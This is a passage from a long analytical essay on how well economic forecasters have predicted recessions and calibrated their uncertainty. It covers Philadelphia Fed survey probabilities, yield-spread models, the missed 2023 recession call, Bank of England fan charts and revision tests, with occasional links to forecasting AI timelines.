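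| Forecast distance | Average probability, quarters when GDP fell | Average probability, other quarters | Skill | False alarm rate when catching 90% of falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 56% | 14% | 0.36 | 16% |
| One quarter | 38% | 16% | 0.19 | 19% |
| Two quarters | 26% | 17% | 0.05 | 64% |
| Three quarters | 19% | 17% | 0.00 | 81% |
| Four quarters | 18% | 18% | −0.05 | 91% |

The last column is based on an alarm that sounds whenever the panel's probability is above a threshold set low enough to catch 18 of the 20 falls in GDP. For the current quarter, a threshold of 25% does this, and the alarm also sounds in 16% of the quarters when GDP rises. To catch as many falls a year ahead, the threshold has to be so low that the alarm sounds in 91% of the quarters when GDP rises, which makes it about as uninformative as an alarm that always sounds.

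The panel's year-ahead forecasts are a real example of calibration without resolution. They gave falls in GDP an average probability of 18%, whether or not one was coming. Since falls happened 14% of the time, these forecasts passed Lahiri and Wang's calibration test, and they did better on the test's overall statistic than any of the shorter-range forecasts. In the final version of the study, *Evaluating probability forecasts for GDP declines using alternative methodologies* (2013), Lahiri and Wang still found skill only up to two quarters ahead, but judged even those forecasts to be imperfectly calibrated.

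Over short horizons, though, forecasters' probabilities showed a risk that their growth forecasts did not. The probability of a fall in real GDP in the next quarter is nicknamed the anxious index. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index*, it stood at 32% in February 2001, one month before a recession began. That was about twice the usual level, yet Loungani and Trehan point out that almost no forecaster had predicted the recession outright.

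The warnings were still often weak. In 10 of the 20 quarters when GDP fell, the panel never put the chance of a decline above 50%, even after the quarter had begun.

### Testing the explanations

GDP figures arrive late and are then revised, which must explain some of the 35 cases in which the consensus had not recognized a recession by October of the year it occurred. Poor data could also help explain why errors were larger for emerging economies, whose statistics are often worse. In April of the year before a recession, growth forecasts were too high by 7.4 points on average in emerging economies, compared with 4.7 points in advanced economies. But recessions in emerging economies were also deeper, which would produce larger errors even with perfect statistics. Better data on current conditions also can't reveal a shock that arrives months later.

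Forecasters also failed to use some data that they could see immediately and that nobody revises. The yield spread is the interest rate on ten-year government bonds minus the rate on three-month Treasury bills. It is usually positive. When the Fed raises short-term rates to slow the economy, the spread shrinks or turns negative, and output tends to weaken a few quarters later. Rudebusch and Williams (2007), in *Forecasting Recessions*, built a model that uses the spread and nothing else:

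probability that GDP falls h quarters from now = N(α + β × spread)

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because β is negative, a smaller spread means a higher probability. They re-estimated α and β every quarter from 1968 to early 2007, using only the figures available at the time, and compared the resulting probabilities with the Philadelphia panel's.

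For the current quarter, the panel was somewhat more accurate than the model, though the difference may have been luck. For three and four quarters ahead, the model was more accurate by a statistically significant margin. Economists widely knew by the late 1980s that the yield spread helped predict recessions, yet the model still generally beat the panel at those horizons from 1988 onward. For the four-quarter forecasts in those years, the best weighted average of the two gave the panel zero weight. Croushore and Marsten (2014), in *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, added the recession of 2007 to 2009 and got the same result. FORRT's *Forecasting Recessions*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another successful replication from 2024.

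This is better evidence of bad reasoning than the missed recessions are, because the forecasters had the information when they made their forecasts. Still, a one-variable model can also be wrong. Short-term rates rose above long-term rates in late 2022 and stayed there for most of the next two years, but no recession followed in 2023 or 2024.

Another explanation is that most economic models assume growth soon returns to normal. If that is the cause, forecasters should miss booms as well. An and colleagues counted 175 boom years, when growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Forecasts for those years also started out near normal, and in December of the boom year they were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. Selecting extreme years afterwards would produce some of this pattern even with good forecasts, but it would not easily explain such a large error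 in December.

Forecasters have predicted recoveries much better than recessions. Loungani and Trehan report that in 26 industrialized countries, forecasts made in April of the year before a recovery averaged 2.1% growth, and actual growth averaged 2.0%. Forecasts made equally far ahead of a recession missed by an average of 3.5 points. Forecasters seem to have assumed each time that the next year would be normal, which would explain both results. They were right about recoveries because most recessions in those countries lasted less than a year. Britain's recession in 1991 lasted longer. Throughout that year, forecasters expected growth to return to normal in 1992, and they accepted only in the middle of 1992 that the recession had entered a second year.

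Some recessions begin with events that no economist could be expected to foresee. In 1990, the consensus forecast for American growth in 1991 stayed above 2% until Iraq invaded Kuwait. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, thought it far from obvious that the economy would have shrunk in 2001 without the attacks of September 11. But forecasters also miss recessions that have no such trigger. When An and colleagues excluded recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, the pattern of errors hardly changed. Errors were larger after banking crises. Loungani and Tamirisa found that in advanced economies, forecasts for recessions a year after a banking crisis were too optimistic by 3.0 points on average, compared with 1.3 points for all recessions, though this rests on only five banking crises.

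Finally, forecasters may see a recession coming and decide not to mention it. A forecaster who wrongly predicts a recession alone looks foolish, whereas one who misses a recession has plenty of company. Gary Shilling, a private forecaster, told *Euromoney* magazine that most economists "are paid to be cheerleaders. Whistle-blowers are unemployable". This explanation is popular, perhaps because it's flattering to suppose that the experts knew all along. The evidence is mostly against it as the main cause:

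- IMF staff don't need to please private clients, and they missed nearly the same recessions. They may have other reasons for tact, since the IMF's members are governments, but it would be a coincidence if those reasons produced almost identical errors.
- Answers to the Philadelphia survey are anonymous, so a false alarm there costs little in reputation. The panel's probabilities were still useless a year ahead.
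- Those probabilities were too high on average. Rudebusch and Williams found that the panel overstated the chance of a fall in GDP by 4 to 6 points. People afraid of false alarms should have understated it.

Rudebusch and Williams also tried weighting missed recessions up to four times as heavily as false alarms, but this didn't improve the panel's results enough to change their main conclusions. Incentives probably matter more for how quickly forecasters change their minds. Forecasters tend to stay close to the consensus and revise in small steps, so they are slower to recognize a recession that has already started. A year ahead, they miss recessions mainly because nobody knows whether one is coming.

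### The recession that everyone expected

In late 2022, economists made the opposite mistake by predicting a recession that did not come. The Fed was raising interest rates quickly to reduce inflation, and in the 1970s that had led to high unemployment and recession. In October, economists polled by *The Wall Street Journal* put the chance of a recession within twelve months at 63%, up from 49% in July, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Recession May Loom, Economists Say* (2022). Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023) reports that Bloomberg's economics team put it at 100% that same month. By December, a Bloomberg poll of 38 economists put the chance of a recession in 2023 at 70%, according to Fox Business' *Is the US economy headed for a recession in 2023?* (2022).

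No recession came, and GDP rose in every quarter of 2023. The *Wall Street Journal* panel's average probability of a recession was still 54% in July 2023 and fell below half only in October, when it reached 48%, according to NAM's *Economists*.

The Philadelphia panel was more cautious. The Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) gives the following probabilities of a fall in GDP, next to the panel's median growth forecasts:

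| Quarter of 2023 | Probability that GDP falls | Median growth forecast (annual rate) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 47.2% | 0.2% |
| Second | 49.4% | 0.2% |
| Third | 46.1% | 0.9% |
| Fourth | 43.5% | 2.1% |

The two columns agree for the first half of the year, because if the median forecast is just above zero, the chance of a decline should be just under 50%. It is harder to see why a panel that expected 2.1% growth in the fourth quarter also saw a 43.5% chance of a decline, unless it thought any decline would be steep or different panelists account for the two numbers.

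The Brier score of these four forecasts is 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Forecasting the historical frequency of 14% each time would have scored 0.02. But events with a probability of 47% fail to happen about half the time, and all four forecasts depended on whether higher interest rates would cause a recession. One such episode can't show that the panel was badly calibrated, or even that the 63% and 70% forecasts were wrong, though it does refute the 100% forecast. On the logarithmic score that Rudebusch and Williams used, a forecaster who gives 100% to something that doesn't happen gets an infinitely bad score, which later successes can't offset.

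The method that An and colleagues used, which counts recessions foreseen and missed, would record the 2023 forecast as a success because the consensus for annual growth stayed positive, even though nearly everyone was far too gloomy. The Philadelphia panel expected growth of 0.7%, and the average in the Blue Chip poll was 0.3%. The St. Louis Fed's *Professional Forecasters Outlook for 2023 and Caveats Based on Past Performance* (2023) reports that the Blue Chip average for the coming year had been below 1% in only one earlier December, during the financial crisis. The ten most optimistic forecasts averaged 1.3%, but by October 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* panel expected growth of 2.2% over the year.

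So many economists were wrong together because they mostly relied on one argument, that inflation would not fall far without a rise in unemployment. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, had made this argument publicly in June 2022. Inflation then fell while unemployment stayed low, which Summers attributed partly to better supplies of oil and other commodities and partly to the Fed's credibility. Dozens of forecasts built on the same argument provide little more evidence than one. The episode also fits what remains of the theory about incentives. Predicting a recession is risky for a forecaster who does it alone, but it was safe in late 2022 because many others were predicting one too.

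Vague forecasts make it hard to know whom to credit for doubting the recession. Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist who had not thought a recession inevitable, told Axios that she was taking "a victory lap". Summers said he had only ever called it a significant risk. Both views are compatible with almost any probability of recession below 100%, so neither can be graded.

### The calls for 2025 and 2026

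During the next, smaller scare, in early 2025, the Philadelphia Fed reported that its panel put the chance of a fall in GDP that quarter at 9.7%, down from 15.0% in the previous survey. GDP then fell at an annual rate of 0.5%, according to figures in an October survey by the National Association for Business Economics, NABE (2025). One quarter of falling GDP is not a recession, and this one reflected a rush to import goods before new tariffs, but the panel had been asked about the chance of a fall in GDP that quarter, not the chance of a recession.

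After the government announced much larger tariffs in April, the panel raised its probability of a fall in GDP in the second quarter from 15.4% to 37.0% and put the probability for the third at 36.1%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025). GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.3% in the second quarter. In the third, it grew at 4.4%, a two-year high, according to The Capital Spectator's *US Growth Expected To Moderate In Next Week’s Q4 GDP Report*. The revision made the panel's Brier score for the second quarter about six times worse, 0.14 instead of 0.02. Three quarters are far too few to judge the panel by, but the first quarter shows that a fall in GDP can surprise forecasters even when the quarter is half over.

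In May 2026, the Philadelphia Fed's panel of forecasters saw a 25.1% chance that GDP would fall in the third quarter. By August it had cut that to 13.3%, and GDP rose. In the August survey, the panel put the chance of a fall in each of the following four quarters at between 20 and 22%. Nearly twenty years earlier, Rudebusch and Williams had complained that during long expansions the panel kept giving about a 20% chance to a downturn a year away. The August figures seem to reflect the same habit, and it would be a mistake to read them as a specific warning about 2027.

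By late 2026, hardly anyone was predicting an early recession. Chinn (2026), in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, wrote that the latest Philadelphia survey showed continued growth and a low probability of a decline. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals across four measures* (2026) found no warning in bond yields, unemployment or jobless claims on 23 November. In a poll of macroeconomists by the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School, the most common answer was that the next recession would start in 2029 or later, most likely because of a collapse in AI spending. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) adds that such a collapse would be hard to separate from a stock market crash, since technology companies make up a third to a half of the S&P 500's value.

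We learn very little from the date. If the chance of a recession were 12% every year, roughly the rate in the 63 countries, there would be a 77% chance (0.88 × 0.88) of no recession in either 2027 or 2028. Someone who knew nothing about the economy in 2026 could have given the same answer.

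## Whether stated uncertainty matches outcomes: the fan-chart record

Forecasters who can't tell when the next recession will come can still estimate how wrong they are likely to be. If a central bank predicts 2% inflation, with an 80% chance that the figure will fall between 1% and 3%, that range is a forecast of the bank's own error, and it too can be checked against outcomes. AI timelines usually take a similar form, with a median year and a range around it, so it matters whether economists' ranges have been the right width. Much of the best evidence comes from the Bank of England, which has presented its inflation forecasts as fan charts since 1996.

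### How the Bank draws the fan

The Bank's earlier chart, used from 1993, showed a line with a shaded band around it. The band extended above and below the line by the average size of the staff's forecast errors over the previous ten years. If errors follow a normal distribution, such a band contains the outcome about 57% of the time. But according to *The Inflation Report projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, 1998), readers often took the edges for upper and lower limits and paid too much attention to small changes in the line. The Bank switched to the fan chart to draw attention to the whole range of possible outcomes.

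The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, has been responsible for the fan since 1997. It chooses a central path, a width and a skew. The central path is the most likely value of inflation at each date (the mode of the distribution), given the committee's main assumptions about the economy. The width starts from the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years, and the committee adjusts it if the future looks more or less uncertain than the past. In February 2003, for example, it temporarily widened the fans because of the threat of war in Iraq. The skew is the mean minus the mode, and it lets the committee treat errors in one direction as more likely than errors in the other.

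To set the skew, staff rerun the forecast under an alternative assumption, and the committee decides how probable that alternative is. In 1997 several building societies, which are mortgage lenders owned by their customers, became banks and gave those customers a windfall. The Bank assumed that people would spend only a small part of the money in the first year. But it thought spending was much more likely to be above this assumption than below it, so it counted the windfalls as an upside risk.

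The Bank then fits a two-piece normal distribution to the three numbers. This joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another at the mode μ:

density at x = A × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ₁²) for x below μ

density at x = A × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ₂²) for x above μ

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads below and above the mode, and A is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The chance of an outcome above the mode is σ₂ / (σ₁ + σ₂). On the chart, the darkest band covers the most likely 10% of outcomes, and paler bands on either side extend the fan to 90%. The Bank leaves the last 10% blank, so one outcome in ten should fall outside a correct fan.

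Skew can put most of a fan chart's probability on one side of the central projection. *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties* (Wallis, 2004) lists the numbers behind the early fans. In November 1997 the central projection for inflation a year later was 2.19%, but the mean was 2.72% and the standard deviation was 0.75 points. Solving for the spreads below and above the central projection gives σ₁ = 0.38 and σ₂ = 1.05. The Bank was therefore giving a 73% chance that inflation would exceed its central projection, and it did, at 2.53%. Wallis had objected to using the mode as the central projection in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart* (1999), because it underestimates average inflation when the risks are mostly upward.

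### Grading a whole distribution

A fan has no single error to square, so economists grade it with the probability integral transform. They find the outcome on the forecast distribution and read off the probability that the forecaster gave to that value or anything lower. In May 2002 the Bank's distribution for inflation a year later was symmetric, with a mean of 2.05% and a standard deviation of 0.52 points. Inflation turned out to be 2.90%, which is 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability below that point, so the transformed value, z, is 0.95. These are five of the 22 year-ahead forecasts that Wallis graded:

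| Forecast published | Mean | Standard deviation | Inflation a year later | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 2.72 | 0.75 | 2.53 | 0.45 |
| August 1998 | 3.00 | 0.62 | 2.17 | 0.08 |
| August 2000 | 2.48 | 0.54 | 2.38 | 0.43 |
| May 2002 | 2.05 | 0.52 | 2.90 | 0.95 |
| November 2002 | 2.41 | 0.48 | 2.58 | 0.64 |

If the forecast probabilities are right, 10% of outcomes will fall below the 10th percentile, 20% below the 20th, and so on. Over many forecasts, the z-values should spread evenly from 0 to 1. If too many are near 0.5, the bands are too wide. If they cluster at both ends, the bands are too narrow, and if they cluster only near 1, the forecasts are too low. Passing this test doesn't make a forecast useful, since a forecast that just repeated the historical distribution of inflation could pass it.

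Even a good forecaster will have an uneven set of z-values by chance, so we need to know how much unevenness to tolerate. An 80% band should miss 4 outcomes in 20. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of exactly k misses is

C(20, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(20−k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k forecasts out of 20. Adding this up from 9 to 20 gives 1.0%. Nine misses would therefore be strong evidence that the band was too narrow.

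Economic forecasts are rarely independent, because they overlap. When a forecaster looks one year ahead every quarter, two successive forecasts share three quarters, and a jump in oil prices during those quarters will cause errors in both. Suppose, as an extreme case, that forecasts always hit or miss in groups of four. Twenty forecasts then amount to only five separate tests, and nine or more forecasts miss only if at least three of the five groups miss. The chance of that is 5.8%, nearly six times what it would be if the forecasts were independent.

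Overlap also produces long runs of errors that look like a failure to learn. The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005) gives the example of growth that has been steady at 2.5% and then jumps to 4% and stays there. A forecaster looking nine quarters ahead will already have made nine forecasts for the quarters from the jump onward, and all nine will be too low, even if she corrects her view as soon as she sees the jump.

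### What the evaluations found

Wallis published the first evaluation of the fans, *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, in 2003. The forecasts for the current quarter were well calibrated, but the fans widened too quickly as the forecast horizon lengthened, and the Bank had overestimated the risk of high inflation. Clements (2004), in *Evaluating the Bank of England density forecasts of inflation*, tested the whole distribution and the probabilities of ranges relevant to the Bank's inflation target. Galbraith and van Norden (2009), summarizing both studies in *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts*, report that the year-ahead fans significantly overstated the chance of high inflation.

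Wallis's 2004 update covered outcomes up to the end of 2003. Of the 22 year-ahead outcomes, 15 fell in the central half of the forecast distribution, where 11 would be expected. This is weak evidence that the fans were too wide, because even if the forecasts were independent and well calibrated, 15 or more outcomes would fall there about 7% of the time. The size of the errors is stronger evidence. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points, while the fans implied 0.59 on average and never less than 0.48. The problem with the skew found earlier had largely disappeared, but only because inflation was unusually high in the first three quarters of 2003, which makes any conclusion about the skew hard to trust.

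The Bank's own assessment followed in 2005 and covered growth as well.

| Forecast | Outcomes | In the central 50% of the fan |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | 24 | 15 (63%) |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Growth, one year ahead | 25 | 13 (52%) |
| Growth, two years ahead | 21 | 15 (71%) |

If the two-year inflation forecasts were independent, the chance of 18 or more outcomes out of 22 falling inside the 50% band would be 0.2%. But the forecasts ran from February 1998 to May 2003, and that period fits only about three forecasts that don't overlap. The chance of three out of three falling inside the band is one in eight. The Bank concluded that its fan charts had been "a reasonably good guide" to the risks, and found no compelling evidence that they should have been narrower.

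The two-year results also call for caution because the Bank has an inflation target and can influence inflation over two years by changing interest rates. Successful policy may therefore account for some of the outcomes near the center of the fan. Wallis preferred to grade the year-ahead forecasts because inflation reacts slowly to interest rates, which leaves the Bank little influence over it within a year.

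At the shortest forecast horizon, 12 of about 30 growth outcomes were above the 98th percentile of the fan, where there should have been fewer than one. The Bank said this was mainly because statisticians later revised the growth figures upward. It then widened the growth fans at short horizons to allow for uncertainty about past growth.

Kevin Dowd judged the inflation fan charts more harshly. In *Backtesting the RPIX inflation fan charts*, he handled the overlap in three ways, one of which was to ignore it, and found serious problems every time, especially in forecasts far ahead. (RPIX is the retail price index without mortgage interest, which the Bank targeted until the end of 2003.) The Bank's tests had also found the worst fit for inflation in forecasts about a year and a half ahead or more, so the two sides disagreed mainly about how much six years of data could prove.

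None of these studies measured the fans' resolution. Galbraith and van Norden did so with forecasts up to the spring of 2008. They reduced each fan to one probability: that inflation would not exceed the target, or that growth would be below 2.5%. The Brier score of such probabilities splits into three parts:

Brier score = variance of outcomes + calibration error − resolution

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each probability the Bank states and how often the event happens when the Bank states that probability. The table shows resolution as a share of its maximum, so 1 would mean perfect foresight.

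| Forecast distance | Inflation: calibration error | Inflation: resolution | Growth: calibration error | Growth: resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.009 | 0.79 | 0.127 | 0.05 |
| Two quarters | 0.014 | 0.53 | 0.085 | 0.11 |
| One year | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.106 | 0.12 |
| Two years | 0.008 | 0.13 | 0.026 | 0.02 |

The square root of the calibration error shows that, one year ahead, the Bank's probabilities were typically off by about 13 percentage points for inflation and 33 for growth. When the Bank thought growth below 2.5% very likely, growth usually turned out to be above 2.5%. But the Bank rarely gave such high probabilities, and Galbraith and van Norden often could not rule out that the large errors for growth were due to chance. They also compared the growth forecasts with revised figures, which would have made the Bank's forecasts look less accurate for the reason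 the Bank had already given.

Resolution declines at longer horizons, as in the American forecasts of falling GDP. The inflation fans contained useful information for about a year ahead. The growth fans contained hardly any even for the current quarter, so they showed little more than how much growth usually varies, and not very accurately.

Later tests gave more favourable results for the inflation fans. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015), with 45 forecasts for each of two price indexes, found the RPIX fans consistent with good calibration and rejected good calibration in only part of the range for the other index. The longest evaluation, in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* by Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), covers 2004 to early 2025 and uses tests designed for overlapping forecasts that assess all forecast horizons together. The inflation fans passed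 all three versions of the test. The growth fans passed only the version that gives most weight to near-term forecasts.

Aikman and colleagues also compared the fans with quantile regressions, which estimate each percentile of the distribution directly from data such as oil prices and credit conditions. The Bank's fans were generally more accurate for inflation, although the regressions did slightly better in the tails three years ahead. For growth, the regressions did better in the tails a year or more ahead. The committee's judgment therefore seems to have improved the inflation forecasts, but not the forecasts of extreme growth outcomes, which people most want to be warned about.

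### What happened in 2008 and 2022

The Bank sets the width of its fans partly from the past ten years of forecast errors, so a long stable period makes the fans narrower. By 2005 the inflation fan was almost half as wide as in 1998. Several economists still thought it too wide. The Bank replied that it couldn't confidently explain why the economy had become so stable, and that some of the causes might be temporary. This was a good argument for keeping the fans wide, but the Bank had been narrowing them.

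The financial crisis followed. According to Galbraith and van Norden, the Bank reported in August 2009 that its forecasts from early 2008 had not given significant probability to the growth and inflation that followed. It widened the growth fan and skewed it downward, but this came more than a year too late to help anyone who had relied on the earlier forecasts.

The inflation miss after the pandemic was larger. British consumer price inflation was 0.7% in January 2021, below the 2% target, and reached 11.1% in October 2022. Wallis had noted that the Bank's central projection for two years ahead was seldom far from the target. Suppose a fan published in late 2020 was centered on 2% and had a standard deviation of 2 points, more than three times the average in Wallis's sample. The probability of inflation of 11.1% or more would still have been less than one in 300,000.

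The committee had reacted by November 2022, when inflation was already more than five times the target. Deputy Governor Ramsden described a "historically large skew" in the inflation fan, according to Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?*, and explained it by the risk that inflation would persist.

American forecasters reacted even less. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a Liberty Street Economics post by Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed, examines the probabilities that individual members of the Philadelphia panel gave to ranges of growth and inflation. Their average uncertainty about the next year's growth doubled when the pandemic struck in 2020. Their uncertainty about inflation rose much less between 2020 and 2022, even though most of them raised their inflation forecasts sharply.

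The inflation fans passed Aikman and colleagues' tests even though the tests cover 2021 and 2022. This is possible because calibration, like bias, is an average over time and can hide failure in the most important episode. A correct 90% band should miss 8 or 9 of the roughly 85 quarters from 2004 to early 2025. A band could miss all eight quarters of 2021 and 2022, contain nearly every other outcome, and still have almost exactly the right number of misses.

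*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) addresses this problem with a method that shows when a forecast goes wrong. In it, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets against the forecaster's calibration. After each outcome, she bets that the pattern of z-values so far will continue. If earlier z-values have clustered near 1, for instance, she gains when the next one is also near 1. Against a calibrated forecaster she can't expect to make money, and the chance that her £1 ever becomes £100 is at most 1%. Reaching £100 is therefore strong evidence of bad calibration, and the growth of her money over time shows when the problem began.

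An ordinary significance test assumes that the researcher chose the sample size in advance. In practice people tend to check a forecaster after a conspicuous miss, which makes false alarms more likely. The gambler's 1% limit holds even if someone checks her winnings every month and stops whenever they like. (For forecasts that overlap, the method splits the series into separate strands and requires stronger evidence.)

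Grob and colleagues applied this to forecasts from statistical models, not central banks, for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Bad calibration was concentrated in particular episodes, and tests on the full sample sometimes missed it. One group of elaborate models, which predict many variables together, was systematically overconfident and failed badly during the financial crisis in the United States and the post-pandemic inflation in the euro area. Simple models, such as a bell curve centered on the latest inflation rate, were generally well calibrated because their bands are based on how much inflation has actually moved, although they predict little.

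### Individual forecasters

The early fans were too wide, but individual economists have mostly made their ranges too narrow. Campbell and Moore studied 16,559 probability forecasts that the Philadelphia panelists had made since 1968. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the panelists were 53% confident in their forecasts on average but were right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

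Panelists' overconfidence depended on how far ahead they were forecasting, which these totals don't show. Del Negro's analysis, which covers growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022, divides each panelist's squared error by the variance implied by their forecast. This ratio should average 1 if stated uncertainty matches outcomes. It averaged between 2 and 4 for forecasts one to two years ahead. For forecasts less than a year ahead, it averaged below 1, so panelists were slightly more accurate than they thought.

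A ratio of 4 means that the typical error was twice as large as the panelist expected, since the variance is the square of the standard deviation. With normally distributed errors, an 80% range would then contain the outcome only 48% of the time, compared with about 64% for a ratio of 2. The estimates are rough, because a few large shocks dominate them. For growth, the evidence of overconfidence is statistically clear only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead, and for inflation Del Negro could not rule out a ratio of 1 at any distance. But panelists disagreed too widely about how uncertain the future was for all of them to have been right. Some consistently implied a standard deviation below 1 point for the next year's growth, while others often implied more than 2.

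Experience doesn't seem to teach forecasters to make their ranges wide enough. *Learning to be overprecise* (2024) examined more than 40,000 ranges that participants in a German survey of financial market professionals gave over 20 years. The ranges were too narrow throughout, and the group showed no sign of learning. Individuals did widen their ranges after a miss and narrow them after a hit, as they should, but not by enough to become calibrated. This pattern is consistent with people taking credit for their hits and blaming their misses on bad luck.

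Overly narrow ranges are also common outside economics. *Overconfidence in probability distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues) reports that ranges people are 90% sure of contain the truth as little as half the time. People put too much probability near their best guess and too little on answers far from it. But they can do much better in some conditions. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore and Swift, 2017) found that forecasters were overconfident by only 3%, and by 1% when they had training and worked in teams.

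The Bank's committee may have avoided the usual overconfidence because it started from a list of past errors, rather than its own sense of certainty, and had to argue for any change. Averaging the panelists' distributions also helps, because when panelists are each too sure of different answers, the average is wider than their individual distributions. An individual expert who gives a range of years for AGI has neither advantage, and is forecasting much further ahead than the two years at which economists were already overconfident. Such ranges are therefore more likely to be too narrow than too wide.

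### Bands built from past errors

A forecaster can base her uncertainty band on past errors instead of her own judgment. The Federal Reserve does roughly this. It extends a band on either side of its policymakers' median forecast by the average error over the past twenty years, as calculated by Reifschneider and Tulip. If the errors are unbiased and normally distributed, the outcome should fall inside the band about 68% of the time. According to their study, as quoted in a column in the Butler Eagle, a local newspaper, such ranges are wide enough that unemployment anywhere from 3 to 7%, or inflation anywhere from 1 to 3%, would not be surprising.

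This method keeps wishful thinking out of the uncertainty estimate, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But it assumes that future errors will be about as large as past ones. That assumption is itself a forecast, and the errors could turn out larger or smaller.

Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research made its inflation bands too wide by basing them on old errors. It set the standard deviation of its forecasts equal to that of its past errors, and for most of the period that Wallis studied it used errors going back to 1982, when inflation was higher and less stable. Its year-ahead forecasts from 1996 to 2001 had a standard deviation of between 1.67 and 2 points, while the actual errors had a standard deviation of 0.37. All the outcomes fell between the 43rd and 69th percentiles of the forecast distributions. In 2002 the Institute dropped the errors from before 1994,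 and the standard deviation fell to 0.71, still nearly twice as large as it should have been.

Choosing how far back to look is therefore also a judgment, and it can matter more than anything else in the calculation. The Bank reported in 2005 that its errors in forecasting inflation about two years ahead had a standard deviation of 1.1 points since 1985, but 0.4 since 1995. Two careful forecasters using the same method could have drawn bands that differed in width by a factor of nearly three. The shorter record was the better guide to the next two years, but even bands based on the longer one would have been far too narrow for 2022.

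The Fed's method had the same problem in 2008. In 2007, when people needed the warning, its twenty-year record came mostly from calm years. Its ranges widened once that record included the financial crisis.

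## How forecasters revise, and what they are rewarded for

A forecaster who uses judgment can react to news immediately, before it shows up in a record of past errors. Anyone can check her revisions for this before the outcome is known, so revisions are a promising way to judge AI timelines.

### When one revision predicts the next

In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a test based on a simple idea: people who use all their information should not be able to predict which way they will next change their minds. Suppose an economist forecasts 3% growth for next year but expects to cut this to 2.5% next month. She already thinks that 3% is too high, so she should cut it now. Let F(t) be her forecast at time t, and suppose it is the average outcome she expects given everything she knows. Then

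expected value of F(t+1), given what she knows at t = F(t)

The expected value of her next revision, F(t+1) − F(t), is therefore zero, whatever her last revision was. She is reacting too slowly if upward revisions tend to follow upward ones, and overreacting if downward revisions tend to follow upward ones.

Nordhaus found that forecasters react too slowly to news, writing that "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly". An and colleagues tested for the same slowness in growth forecasts for 63 countries, using the revision between October and the following April to predict the revision between that April and the next October. The table shows the regression slopes, which should be zero if forecasters use all their information.

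| Forecasts | All countries | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| IMF | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

When the consensus forecast rose by one point over the winter, it typically rose by about another third of a point by October. Only the IMF's slope of 0.09 in advanced economies could plausibly be due to chance.

In recession years the slope fell to about 0.09 for the consensus and about 0.02 for the IMF. Neither differs significantly from zero, and An and colleagues concluded that forecasters did not revise too slowly in recessions. But the slope shows only whether the forecasts cut most by April were also the ones cut most afterwards, because the regression has a separate term for the average extra cut in recession years, which was about 1.6 points between April and October. The result is therefore consistent with the same forecasters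 having missed nearly all of those recessions a year ahead.

The extra cut of 1.6 points doesn't prove that forecasters were slow either, because nobody knew in April which years would turn out to be recessions. An and colleagues cite other studies that found forecasters react faster in downturns. A plausible reason is that people follow the news more closely when it is dramatic.

### Why a panel can be slower than its members

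Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced a related test in 2015, which does require outcomes. It uses the latest revision to predict the forecast error:

outcome − F(t) = a + b × (F(t) − F(t−1)) + noise

Suppose the consensus forecast for inflation is 2%, and news should raise it to 5%. If the consensus rises only to 4%, it has moved by 2 points and is still 1 point too low on average, so b is 0.5. The consensus has moved two thirds of the way to 5%. In general, it moves a share 1 / (1 + b) of the way. A negative b means it has moved too far.

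For American inflation forecasts three quarters ahead, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at 1.2, which implies that the consensus moved only 45% of the way. Their average estimate for 13 variables in the Philadelphia survey was close to 0.7, which implies 59%. If the consensus always closes the same share of the gap, the slope in Nordhaus's test is the share that remains, so An and colleagues' slope of 0.35 implies that forecasters moved 65% of the way.

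Both results are about averages. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the same regression on individual forecasters. They used 22 series of forecasts from the Philadelphia survey and a Blue Chip survey, going back as far as 1968. These are some of the slopes for the Philadelphia panel:

| Forecast of | Consensus | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
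| Real GDP growth | 0.44 | −0.15 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month interest rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Ten-year interest rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 | −0.59 |

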